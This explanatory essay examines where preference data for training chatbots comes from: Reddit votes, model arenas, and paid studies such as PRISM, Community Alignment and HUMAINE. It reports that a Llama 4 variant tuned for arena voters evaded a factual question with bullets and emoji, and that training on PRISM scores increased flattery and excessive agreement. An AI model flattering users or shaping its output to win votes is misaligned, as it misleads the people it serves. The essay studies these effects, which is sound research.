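A company can write guidelines for its contractors, but it's less clear that anyone could write down what a forum's members want. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much of a group's taste stated criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts, including jokes, stories, academic papers and computer code, along with real decisions about them. Some decisions came from crowds, such as upvotes, and others from editors or prize juries who picked a few winners.

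For each kind of decision, they trained one model on the full text and another only on scores for written criteria or automatic checks, such as whether a joke has a misdirection and a reveal. They measured both by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, which is 0.5 for guessing. The share of predictable taste that the criteria capture is then

(AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC with full text − 0.5)

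For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, where members post short stories, the two figures were 0.665 and 0.792, so the criteria captured about 57% of what the full model could predict. For editors' best-of lists of fiction, the criteria captured all of it. Across the subjects studied, expert picks were the easiest to reduce to criteria and community votes the hardest. The gap between the two figures tended to grow with the number of people involved in a decision.

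Jokes on r/Jokes were an exception among the crowds, with criteria capturing about 85%. The collection also includes jokes chosen by magazines and prize judges, but these were different jokes, so they don't show whether crowds and editors would pick the same ones. The closest to a direct comparison is for academic papers, where criteria that predict citations by other researchers agreed only loosely with criteria that predict prizes, with a rank correlation of 0.47. This suggests that popularity and expert approval can reward different qualities within one field, although citations are not the same as upvotes.

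If this holds for forums generally, Spangher and colleagues have identified an advantage of votes over instructions. Votes carry information about taste that nobody has managed to put into a guideline. But a developer can't easily inspect what a reward model has learned from votes, or decide in advance which parts to leave out.

### Which Reddit?

"Reddit's taste" is an average over communities that disagree, and it depends on which communities a developer includes and how many pairs each contributes. Park and colleagues had 49.3 million comments from r/wallstreetbets and 426,000 from r/askscience. A developer who sampled comments in proportion to these totals would take about 116 from r/wallstreetbets for every one from r/askscience, and r/wallstreetbets users' dislike of seriousness would dominate the result. Sampling equally from each would produce a different reward model from the same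 website, and neither choice is neutral.

Park and colleagues found that many people who commented in more than one of the subreddits they studied wrote differently in each. The same people were much more humorous and sarcastic, and less polite, in r/shittyaskscience than in r/askscience. Regulars of r/wallstreetbets were more polite and formal in r/stocks. People who commented in both r/democrats and r/republican, however, wrote in much the same way in each. These results don't show how people vote, but they make it likely that a forum's norms affect its members' behaviour as well as attracting members who already agree with them.

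The Stanford dataset draws on 18 subreddits where people ask strangers for help or an explanation, several of them strictly moderated. They don't include r/wallstreetbets or r/RoastMe, where users invite insults. Choosing these subreddits is sensible for training an assistant, but it also means choosing their norms. Even so, Movva and colleagues found that Reddit votes favour jokes and informality that some other feedback sources penalise.

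The date of the data also matters. In 2021, some members of r/wallstreetbets left to found r/wallstreetbetsnew, which they hoped would be less toxic. According to Park and colleagues' estimates, the new forum came to favour more supportive and less humorous comments, while the original moved in the opposite direction. A developer would therefore have got different norms from r/wallstreetbets votes collected before the split than from votes collected after it.

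## 2023 to 2026: anonymous voters in model arenas

Visitors to a model arena ask a question and vote on the answers that two AI models give. The best-known arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a free website run by LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. The project moved to its own website in 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the founders turned it into a company in April 2025. By February 2026 it had shortened its name from LMArena to Arena. It now reports more than 5 million users and 60 million conversations a month.

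Arena votes can reach AI training directly, because the company publishes some of them and lets AI developers request a share of the votes on their own models. The votes also have an indirect effect, because developers want to rank highly and so have a reason to release whichever version of a model visitors like best.

### From a vote to a ranking

Suppose a visitor asks for a three-day itinerary in Lisbon. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. The visitor can ask both models a follow-up question or vote immediately, with four buttons for choosing either answer, calling a tie or rejecting both. The site reveals the models' names only to people who vote, so curiosity is one reason to vote, and visitors can satisfy it without comparing the answers carefully.

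The arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, the same one that reward models use, but it scores whole models instead of single answers. Its scale comes from chess ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score A − score B) / 400))

A model that leads its opponent by 100 points should win about 64% of their decided contests, and one that leads by 400 points about 91%. Fitting all the scores together accounts for the opponents each model has faced. But if visitors like long answers, a model that writes them will earn a higher score, and readers can't tell why from the score alone.

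### The founders' case for trusting the votes

Chiang and colleagues argued that the visitors' prompts were varied and hard enough to separate good models from weaker ones. They sorted the prompts into 600 topics, the largest of which made up only about 1% of the total. They also had GPT-4-Turbo compare GPT-4's and Llama-2-70b's answers to small samples of prompts. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on prompts about programming games in Python, but only 53% of the time on film recommendations.

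To check the votes, the researchers had graduate students at Berkeley rejudge random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students, who didn't know which model had written which answer, spent three to five minutes on each pair and checked facts with a search engine.

| GPT-4-Turbo against | Crowd and expert agree | Two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
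| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most of the gap between the crowd and the experts to visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors.

These figures are only partly reassuring, because GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than its opponents. The experts preferred it 82.5% to 89.4% of the time, so anyone who always picked it would have matched each expert more often than the real voters did. Two people choosing independently, one picking GPT-4-Turbo as often as the crowd did and the other as often as an expert did, would agree on roughly 67% to 75% of pairs by chance. These calculations are approximate because they ignore ties. The test suggests that visitors can usually recognise a much better model, but it is weak evidence about close contests between leading models, where style can more easily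 decide the result.

### What kind of place an arena is

Arena visitors get no guidelines, but the setting still encourages some habits. The French government has run its own arena, compar:IA, since October 2024. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), who run the site, are unusually frank about such habits and list the platform's weaknesses at length in *compar:IA*.

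They expect most voters to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and think publicity through schools and universities strengthens this tilt. Since the site doesn't ask for an account or personal details, they can't measure how unusual the voters are or correct for it. The founders of Chatbot Arena also expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers.

Termignon and colleagues also suspect that many people come to test the models rather than to get something done, and so write shorter, simpler prompts. Visitors know that the government may publish what they type, which discourages questions about work or anything confidential. Data from Chatbot Arena fit this description. Its early conversations averaged 1.3 turns, compared with 2.3 in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations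 from November 2024 to April 2025 and found that about a fifth of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. They mention a popular puzzle of the time, counting the r's in "strawberry".

Arena voters are also not accountable to anyone, and can vote without reading to the end. Termignon and colleagues warn that some voters probably do this, and that they may judge by length, tone or formatting instead. They think voters may favour answers that are longer, chattier or more confident, or that use more emoji, even when the information is no better, and may see faster answers as more reliable. They present these as likely biases and do not measure them.

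A fairly small group can also have a large influence. In the votes Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of voter identifiers, which the site derives from network addresses, accounted for 22% of the total. The founders also acknowledged that their method measured helpfulness and overlooked safety, which matters because arena visitors tend to vote against refusals.

### 2024: adjusting the ranking for length and formatting

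In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users thought was better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) investigated whether presentation explained this. The method adds style to the ranking formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength A − strength B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is the relative difference between the two answers in length, headings, bold text or lists. For length, LMSYS divides the gap by the combined length of both answers, so 40 words against 20 counts as a much bigger difference than 520 against 500. It then puts all four features on a common scale. The regression estimates the γ's, which measure how much each feature sways voters, along with the models' strengths.

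Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one unit longer than an otherwise equal rival wins 56% of the time. The advantage is modest in a single vote, but a model that always writes at length benefits from it repeatedly.

| Model | Original rank | Rank adjusted for style |
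|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

The top two models kept their places. LMSYS cautioned that the analysis was observational. A longer answer may really be better, for instance because it shows its reasoning, in which case the adjustment removes some quality along with the style.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, because newer models on the arena seemed more expressive than older ones. Developers may have made models sound warmer to suit the voters, but they could have had other reasons. The adjustment changes only the ranking, not the votes, so a reward model trained on those votes can still learn to favour length.

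### April 2025: Meta's special entry

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model reached second place on the arena leaderboard. Users were puzzled because the version available to them didn't seem that good. A press article, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, attributes the mismatch to Meta having entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", in the arena.

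The arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site and promised to update their policies.

Surge AI, a company that sells human labelling, says that when the special version was asked for the time, it avoided answering and responded with bulleted options, bold text and emoji. The company also says it examined 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That figure deserves some caution, because Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing the shortcomings of unpaid voters, and a disagreement rate means little unless we know how often the company's own experts disagree with one another.

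"Human preference" in the arena's statement meant, in practice, the preference of people who visit arenas. Meta prepared one version of its model for them and released another for everyone else, so it apparently didn't expect the two audiences to want quite the same thing.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the arena's reply

Later the same month, Singh and colleagues argued that the arena's rules favoured large companies. Companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish the score of only one. In records of 2 million battles and 243 models, the researchers found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed variants shortly before releasing Llama 4. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

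Choosing the best of several scores can inflate a model's ranking through luck alone. A measured score is a model's true strength plus some error from the limited number of votes, and the highest of 27 scores probably includes an error in the model's favour. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

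Arena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. It also rejected a simulation in which private testing added many more points, because Singh and colleagues had chosen how much the variants differed. (Their paper gives the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.) Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It said that a policy published in March 2024 let any company test as many variants as the site could handle. For companies that had tested more than 10 models at once, it also promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

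The reply is persuasive about luck, since new votes correct a lucky score, but they don't undo the choice of model. If 27 variants differ in tone, length and willingness to joke, and a company releases the one that scored best, the released model will tend to have the manner that arena visitors like. The arena regards this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. This selection also lets the visitors' norms influence a model without anyone training a reward model on their votes.

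Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on arena data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training data from arena battles. They then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

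| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The arena objected that no human had voted in this test, so it didn't demonstrate a gain on the real leaderboard. That's fair, although rankings on ArenaHard correlate closely with the arena's own. The models also imitated example answers rather than learning from votes, so they may have improved by becoming familiar with the kinds of questions arena users ask, not by picking up those users' taste. Either way, the gain was specific to arena prompts, since general knowledge didn't improve.

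### The same models, judged more harshly

Arena norms also seem to change over time, since voters increasingly reject both answers. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes on unchanged models and found that the share of "both are bad" votes for a given pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough early and late votes to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

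Chen and colleagues describe a voter as having a threshold, r, that an answer must reach to be acceptable. If the voter sees the two answers as having qualities q₁ and q₂, the vote is "both are bad" when

max(q₁, q₂) < r

If r rises, people reject more answers even if the answers stay the same. Closer reading also leads to more rejections, because people notice more flaws and q falls. The votes don't show which explanation is right. Harder prompts would also increase rejections, but the trend was still 1.30 points a month for easy, single-turn prompts in English. Among returning voters, it was 1.90 points a month. Newcomers also became stricter, by 1.25 points for each month later they started voting. Seeing a strong model in the previous battle didn't make people harsher, so voters were probably not just reacting to the last thing they had read.

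Meanwhile the models on offer improved a great deal. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet 20.6% of all votes in August 2024 were "both are bad", compared with 19.4% in May 2023, apparently because voters' expectations had risen too.

This matters most for developers who use votes to decide whether an answer is good enough, because an answer that passed in 2023 might have failed a year later. Preference pairs seem safer, since the stronger model won about 66.5% of decisive votes in 2024, with no upward or downward trend. But voters' tastes could still have changed, because they could have grown tired of emoji and fonder of tables while choosing the stronger model equally often. Chen and colleagues couldn't check this because their records contained no text.

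### Accuracy, length and disagreement among voters

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) did have the text of the battles they analysed. Their data covered 128,317 English-language battles from the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored every answer for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. On a sample of answers, its scores fell in the same band (low, medium or high) as those of a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, about 81% of the time.

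Their statistical model estimates how accuracy and 13 features of style each affect the vote when everything else is equal. It also allows voters to differ in what they like. For a voter with average tastes who doesn't reject both answers, it implies these win rates:

| First answer compared with the second | First answer wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
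| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Has a table | 54% |
| Sounds tentative | 48% |

Accuracy matters more to voters than anything else measured, which counts against the harshest criticism of arenas. But voters mainly punish bad errors. Raising an answer's accuracy score from 7 to 10, near the top of the scale, helps it slightly less than making it one standard deviation longer. LMSYS worried that length might merely stand in for quality. Length still helped when Fradkin and colleagues held judged accuracy constant, although a longer answer could be more complete or useful without being more accurate.

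Voters disagree more than the averages suggest. Answers with tables win slightly more often, but an estimated 42% of voters prefer answers without them. About 46% dislike emoji, even though emoji help a little on average. An estimated 16% give no weight to accuracy, assuming that nobody prefers errors. Without that assumption, the data are equally consistent with 10% of voters mildly favouring less accurate answers. This seems more likely to reflect mistakes by the automated judge or voters who misjudge accuracy than a real preference for errors.

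A reward model trained on all these votes would slightly reward tables and emoji, which would suit neither the people who love them nor the people who can't stand them. An arena resembles Reddit in this respect, but its factions aren't labelled the way subreddits are. Fradkin and colleagues treated each battle as separate, so some of the apparent disagreement could come from the same person wanting different things on different days.

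### Arenas with other rules

The format has spread beyond chat. According to the market-research firm Sacra, Arena now runs similar votes on code, images, video and web search. In the coding arena, visitors can try the two finished apps before choosing, so they can judge more than how the code looks. Arena also sells Max, a product that learns from millions of votes which model suits each prompt and sends the prompt to that model. Others have built arenas for specialists, such as *DSArena* (2026), where people compare complete data-science reports.

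Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the four buttons in *SciArena* but tried to change the norms. They began with 102 researchers, who asked questions about the scientific literature. They told the models to write plain text and had another model remove any remaining formatting. Of 20,832 votes, 587 (2.8%) were "both bad", compared with 17% in the Chatbot Arena data that Chen and colleagues used. Newer models, or the system that supplied them with relevant papers, could explain much of that difference. The effect of the formatting rule is more predictable. A reward model can't learn a taste for bold text or emoji from votes on answers that contain neither.

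## 2024 to 2026: participants recruited for their values or their background

Contractors, forum members and arena visitors are an unrepresentative sample of chatbot users. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has labels from 115 workers, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, and arena voters are self-selected. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) object to treating such groups as representative of a "generic human", and to the fact that contractors usually have to apply a technology company's idea of a good answer rather than their own. Most published datasets also contain little information about the people who gave the labels, so it is hard to check whose preferences a reward model has learned.

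Kirk and colleagues tested how the choice of raters affects which model is selected for everybody. They drew groups from their US sample, used each group's ratings to select one model, and looked at how the rest of the sample had rated that model. When only men chose, the population as a whole tended to get a model it liked less. No choice would have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when participants saw it beside other models.

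Three projects have since recruited people either to hear their values or to match a population. PRISM came from a team led from the University of Oxford, and Community Alignment from Meta. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents the third, HUMAINE. All three authors work for Prolific, which sells researchers access to participants and so benefits if people come to distrust votes from anonymous volunteers.

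| | PRISM | Community Alignment | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, in five countries | 23,404, in the US and UK |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28 to $90 | £9 |
| Answers on screen | Up to four, drawn from 21 models | Four, from one model | Two, drawn from 28 models |
| Judgement | A score for each answer | One favourite | A winner or a tie, on five questions |

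### PRISM: scoring answers on contested subjects

PRISM's participants also came through Prolific, in November and December 2023. The researchers matched samples in the UK and the US to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, then ran 33 separate national studies so that no other region would dominate. Everyone spoke English, and the group still leaned white, Western and educated.

Participants first filled in a survey in which they described their values, wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave, and rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. They then held six conversations: two on any topic, two on "something important to you or that represents your values", and two on something that people in their community, culture or country would disagree about. Conversations about controversy turned to abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict,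 and those about values turned to relationships, religion and looking for work. When participants could choose any topic, they asked more about recipes and travel.

After the opening message, participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it, so that one score would not anchor the next. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers at every later turn. Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words, partly so that length would not determine the scores, and gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

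Scores contain more information than a single choice. If someone scores four answers 80, 75, 40 and 10, those scores yield six preference pairs, including one in which the 40 beats the 10. Picking only a favourite, as in Community Alignment, would yield three pairs, because the order of the other answers would be unknown. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes this difference and adds that scores also allow an estimate of how strongly someone prefers one answer to another. The standard training formula ignores that strength, so 80 against 75 counts the same as 80 against 10 unless a developer changes it.

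OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and small open models such as Zephyr 7B did significantly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, the people or the incentives of the task could explain the difference, and they can't separate the three. But a comparison within PRISM holds the people roughly constant, since nearly everyone had all three kinds of conversation. Zephyr ranked high when the subject was controversial and lower when participants could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Developers have long since replaced these models, but the result still shows that a request to discuss controversial subjects can change which model the same people appear to prefer.

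### Community Alignment: answers written to differ in values

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that even carefully recruited raters can't choose a viewpoint that none of the answers expresses. Before collecting their dataset, the Meta researchers measured how serious this problem is.

The study used two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise personal autonomy. The polling company YouGov showed 15,000 people in five countries everyday prompts with answers selected to represent different positions on these scales. Choices varied widely within every country. The ordinary answers of 21 models clustered at the secular and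 self-expressive ends of the scales, and their English answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

The usual way to get several answers from a model is to sample repeatedly, with some randomness. For a given prompt, a set of four answers produced this way included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Community Alignment instead had one model write all the answers together so that they differed in values. When a procrastinator asked for a chat, for example, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote one reply about the task the person was avoiding and another praising self-care. This method raised the figure for traditional values to 60%, and the figure for survival values from 30% to 53%.

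To test whether this affects training, the researchers had GPT-4o label which answer to each of PRISM's prompts better fitted a chosen value. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it on the labels by direct preference optimisation. The table shows how often the trained model's answers fitted the value better than the original model's, where 50% means no change.

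| Value used for the labels | PRISM's original answers, from 21 models | Answers prompted to differ, from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 62% | 81% |

One judge with fixed preferences produced the labels in both columns, so the gap must come from the answers. Even a perfectly consistent traditionalist would have taught the model little by judging PRISM's answers. The researchers are more confident about this failure than about their remedy, because they tested the remedy on only two scales and people care about many other things.

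Community Alignment was collected in two waves in 2025, through a data-labelling company that set pay by country and education. Participants first judged answers to ready-made prompts on matters such as travel, shopping and writing. The model that drafted these prompts was told to avoid politics, health and several other sensitive areas. Participants then wrote their own prompts, following the same request as in PRISM. In the first turn, three of the four answers differed in values and the fourth was Llama's ordinary short reply. In later turns, all four differed in values. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset also contains direct evidence of disagreement.

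The instructions were nearly the opposite of InstructGPT's. Participants read, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value," and were advised to ignore news and social media trends. People may not be able to follow such advice, but nobody asked them to imagine a customer assistant.

### HUMAINE: weighting the raters to match a population

Petrova and colleagues wanted to improve on arenas, so they designed their project to rank models rather than train them, though they have published the judgements. They recruited people in 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. The median conversation had six turns, far more than was usual in the early Chatbot Arena. Participants then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on each of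 four qualities.

Filling the groups to similar sizes gives small groups enough data but makes the total unlike the population. The analysis corrects for this with census figures. It estimates an overall strength for each model, plus a positive or negative effect for each group of raters, and combines them:

adjusted strength = overall strength + 0.58 × (average age effect + average ethnicity effect + average politics effect)

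Each average weights groups by their share of the population, and the factor 0.58, or 1/√3, keeps the three sets of effects from outweighing the overall strength. For example, if a model gains 0.3 among people under 35, loses 0.3 among those over 55, and is unaffected in between, the two effects cancel when the age groups are of equal size. If census figures show 25% of adults in the youngest group and 40% in the oldest, the average becomes −0.045 and the model's strength drops slightly.

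The weights correct the size of each group but not which people are in it. A 60-year-old who does paid studies online is probably more at ease with computers than most people of that age, and giving that person's answers more weight doesn't change that. By contrast, many of the Meta team's participants over 55 struggled with the labelling software and needed help by video call, which delayed their work or left it unfinished.

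Age affected the rankings more than anything else Petrova and colleagues measured. Among the 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people over 55, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and ranked first overall. Newer models have replaced both, and they may not split opinion by age in the same way.

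A shift in rank can exaggerate a difference in taste, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, and a small change in a model's strength can move it several places. It is also unclear whether older and younger people wanted different things from the same answers, because they chose their own topics, and in PRISM older participants talked more about elections and travel. If one model is better at travel advice, it will do well with older people even if everyone judges travel advice alike. The published analysis adjusts for age, ethnicity and politics together, but not for topic.

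Judgements of the separate qualities were less informative. Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Most conversations were requests for information, often about health, sport, technology or cooking, and two good models will rarely differ ethically when asked for something like a recipe. So despite the careful sampling, these judgements are weak evidence of what people want from a model in a dangerous or delicate situation.

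### What people say they value and what they reward

PRISM, unusually, asked participants what they wanted from an AI before they rated anything. On average, they scored the importance of helpfulness and factuality at close to 90 out of 100, safety at about 80, and reflecting their own values at only 54, with wide disagreement on the last. Kirk and colleagues found that these priorities were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for their choices.

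*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed the scores of 29,347 opening answers from PRISM, comparing each answer with others to the same prompt and adjusting for which model wrote it. The table shows how the score changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

| Feature of the answer | Change in score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
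| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Phrases expressing caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the largest effect, even though PRISM's designers had tried to remove it with a 50-word limit. The median answer was 57 words long. The survey didn't ask participants about length, so this result doesn't contradict their stated preferences.

By one measure, people who care more about a quality don't reward it more. Chen and colleagues matched each quality in the survey with something a computer can count, and people who gave a quality higher priority rewarded its counterpart by only 0.08 points more, which is indistinguishable from zero. But some of the counterparts were crude. The one for factuality was the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words, so an answer full of invented names would score high.

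The researchers therefore tried a second measure, based on how other participants had perceived each model, and the link rose to 0.93 points. People who put factuality first did tend to give higher scores to models that others found factual. So stated priorities do correspond to ratings at the level of general impressions. They don't show which features of the text produce those impressions, and longer answers also struck people as more factual.

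Participants' specific requests were more revealing than their survey priorities. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments rewarded length less in later conversations. The researchers' automatic rules detected requests from only 7% of participants and missed most requests. Adding participants' survey priorities to a model that predicted their choices did not detectably improve its predictions.

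Changes of mind probably don't explain the gap. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original participants back after two years and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave. By then the share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, yet 92% said the statement still reflected their preferences. People easily agree with their own words, but fewer than half of the participants edited theirs when given the chance, and most edits were small.

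A reward model trained on PRISM's scores in the usual way has no access to participants' survey answers. It can learn to favour length even if no participant named it as a priority, and it will learn about factuality only to the extent that participants noticed it when scoring. A developer who wants to follow what people say they value has to use their statements as a separate input.

### The norms of a paid study

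People who discuss abortion with a chatbot for a university study are being paid, know that researchers will read the conversation, and have just described their guiding principles in a survey. These conditions may well lead them to favour courteous answers that give both sides, but this is an inference. Testing it would require the same people to judge the same answers in a study and in a more casual setting, which none of these projects did.

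The indirect evidence is mixed. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's raters mark down the informality that Reddit voters reward, which fits the idea of decorum. Chen and colleagues found that the penalty for refusals was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial subjects, so participants seem to have had some sympathy for a model that declined to take part. But they still disliked refusals overall, and cautious phrases did not raise an answer's rating.

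*PRISM-X* shows more directly what training on these scores does. Kirk and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the PRISM data, had the returning participants talk to the resulting models without knowing which was which, and used GPT-5.4 to rate the models' behaviour from 1 to 10. Training lowered opinionatedness, meaning a willingness to commit to a position, by 0.11. A drop would be expected if participants had rewarded balance, but this one was very small, and opinionatedness had no effect on the returning participants' scores. Training had a larger effect on flattery and excessive agreement, which rose by 0.50, and on acting like a friend rather than a tool, which rose by 0.63. Participants rewarded both, even with length held constant. If paid studies have a norm of decorum, it apparently doesn't keep participants from rewarding flattery and friendliness. The taste for flattery may not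 be specific to recruited participants, since nobody ran the same experiment with arena visitors or contractors.

Norms can also enter through quality control. In HUMAINE, an AI monitor warned participants who sent single-word or repetitive messages, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings. This affected fewer than 1.6% of participants, but the others knew that the researchers expected a certain level of effort. Community Alignment went further by requiring participants to explain some of their choices in writing, and auditors graded the explanations as high, medium or low quality. The company removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed this or other checks.

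In one published explanation, a participant praises a response for its "measured advice". That kind of reason is easy to write down, but someone who just found an answer funny has less to write, and may start choosing answers that are easier to defend. The researchers haven't reported whether choices differed when participants had to give a reason. Participants also had to write their explanations in English, whatever language the conversation was in, so that the vendor's managers could check them. The team suspects this made it harder to recruit people with less education outside English-speaking countries.

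## 2025: sources found to reward opposite behaviour on humour, informality and criticism

Studies of single sources are hard to compare because they measured different traits in different ways. For instance, Goyal and colleagues labelled the values in popular Reddit comments, while LMSYS counted the headings in arena answers. Researchers who choose traits in advance can also miss preferences they didn't think to look for.

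In October 2025, Movva and colleagues published a method that finds the traits automatically and used it to compare sources directly. They analysed seven datasets, five from the sources described so far: HH-RLHF for contractors, a later version of the Stanford dataset for Reddit, votes from Chatbot Arena, and PRISM and Community Alignment for recruited participants. Several traits that help an answer win in one source make it lose in another.

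The researchers first removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, because correctness may decide which response is preferred. They also removed non-English prompts, so the Community Alignment results cover only about a third of that dataset.

### From two answers to a named trait

The method starts with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI model that gives 1,536 numbers for each answer, and subtracted one answer's list from the other's:

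difference = embedding of A − embedding of B

The result records how the two answers differ, but a person can't read it because no single number stands for something like "is funnier".

To make the differences readable, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that turns each difference into 32 numbers, called features, sets most of them to zero, and tries to rebuild the original 1,536 numbers from the rest. On average, about four features per pair are nonzero. The limit applies to a whole batch, so for 100 pairs the network keeps the 400 strongest of 3,200 values, and a pair that differs in many ways can use more than four. The idea is that two answers to the same prompt usually differ in only a few respects, and that a network limited to so few features will learn the most common contrasts.

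Each feature's sign shows which answer has more of the trait it tracks. If a feature tracked humour, a positive value would mean that answer A is funnier, a negative value that answer B is funnier, and zero that they don't differ in humour. The features are therefore the dataset's measurable preferences, and the method finds them without using the labels.

The network's features come without labels, so GPT-5 read five pairs with high values of each feature and described how the answers differed. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then tested the description on 300 other pairs by marking which answer fitted it better, or neither. If the marks correlate with the feature's values, the description is at least partly right. Movva and colleagues generated five descriptions for each feature, kept the best, and dropped the feature if that description had no statistically significant correlation. About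 20 of the 32 features survived in a typical dataset. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, only about five did.

The descriptions are often rough. Across all 32 features, including the ones that didn't survive, the correlation between marks and values averaged 0.33. Even a surviving description can mislead. In PRISM, a feature described as "neutral, impersonal tone; avoids first-person opinions" helps an answer, while one described as "avoids personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone" hurts it. The two features must differ in some way that the descriptions don't capture. Movva and colleagues recommend treating a description as a starting point and reading the examples behind it.

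The last step brings in the labels. For each feature separately, a regression estimates

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β × feature value + γ × difference in word count)

where β is the effect of the feature with length held constant. Movva and colleagues convert this effect into a win-rate change, which compares pairs where A has more of the trait with pairs where B does. This definition makes the numbers look larger than a reader might expect. Suppose an answer with the trait beats an equally long answer without it with probability p. Because the order of the answers is random, the change is about p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A change of +10 points therefore means that the answer with the trait wins about 55% of the time, not 60%.

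The regression shows which traits correlate with winning, but not whether they cause it. This matters less for training, because a reward model can learn a correlation even if raters didn't care about the trait.

### How much of the raters' choices the features explain

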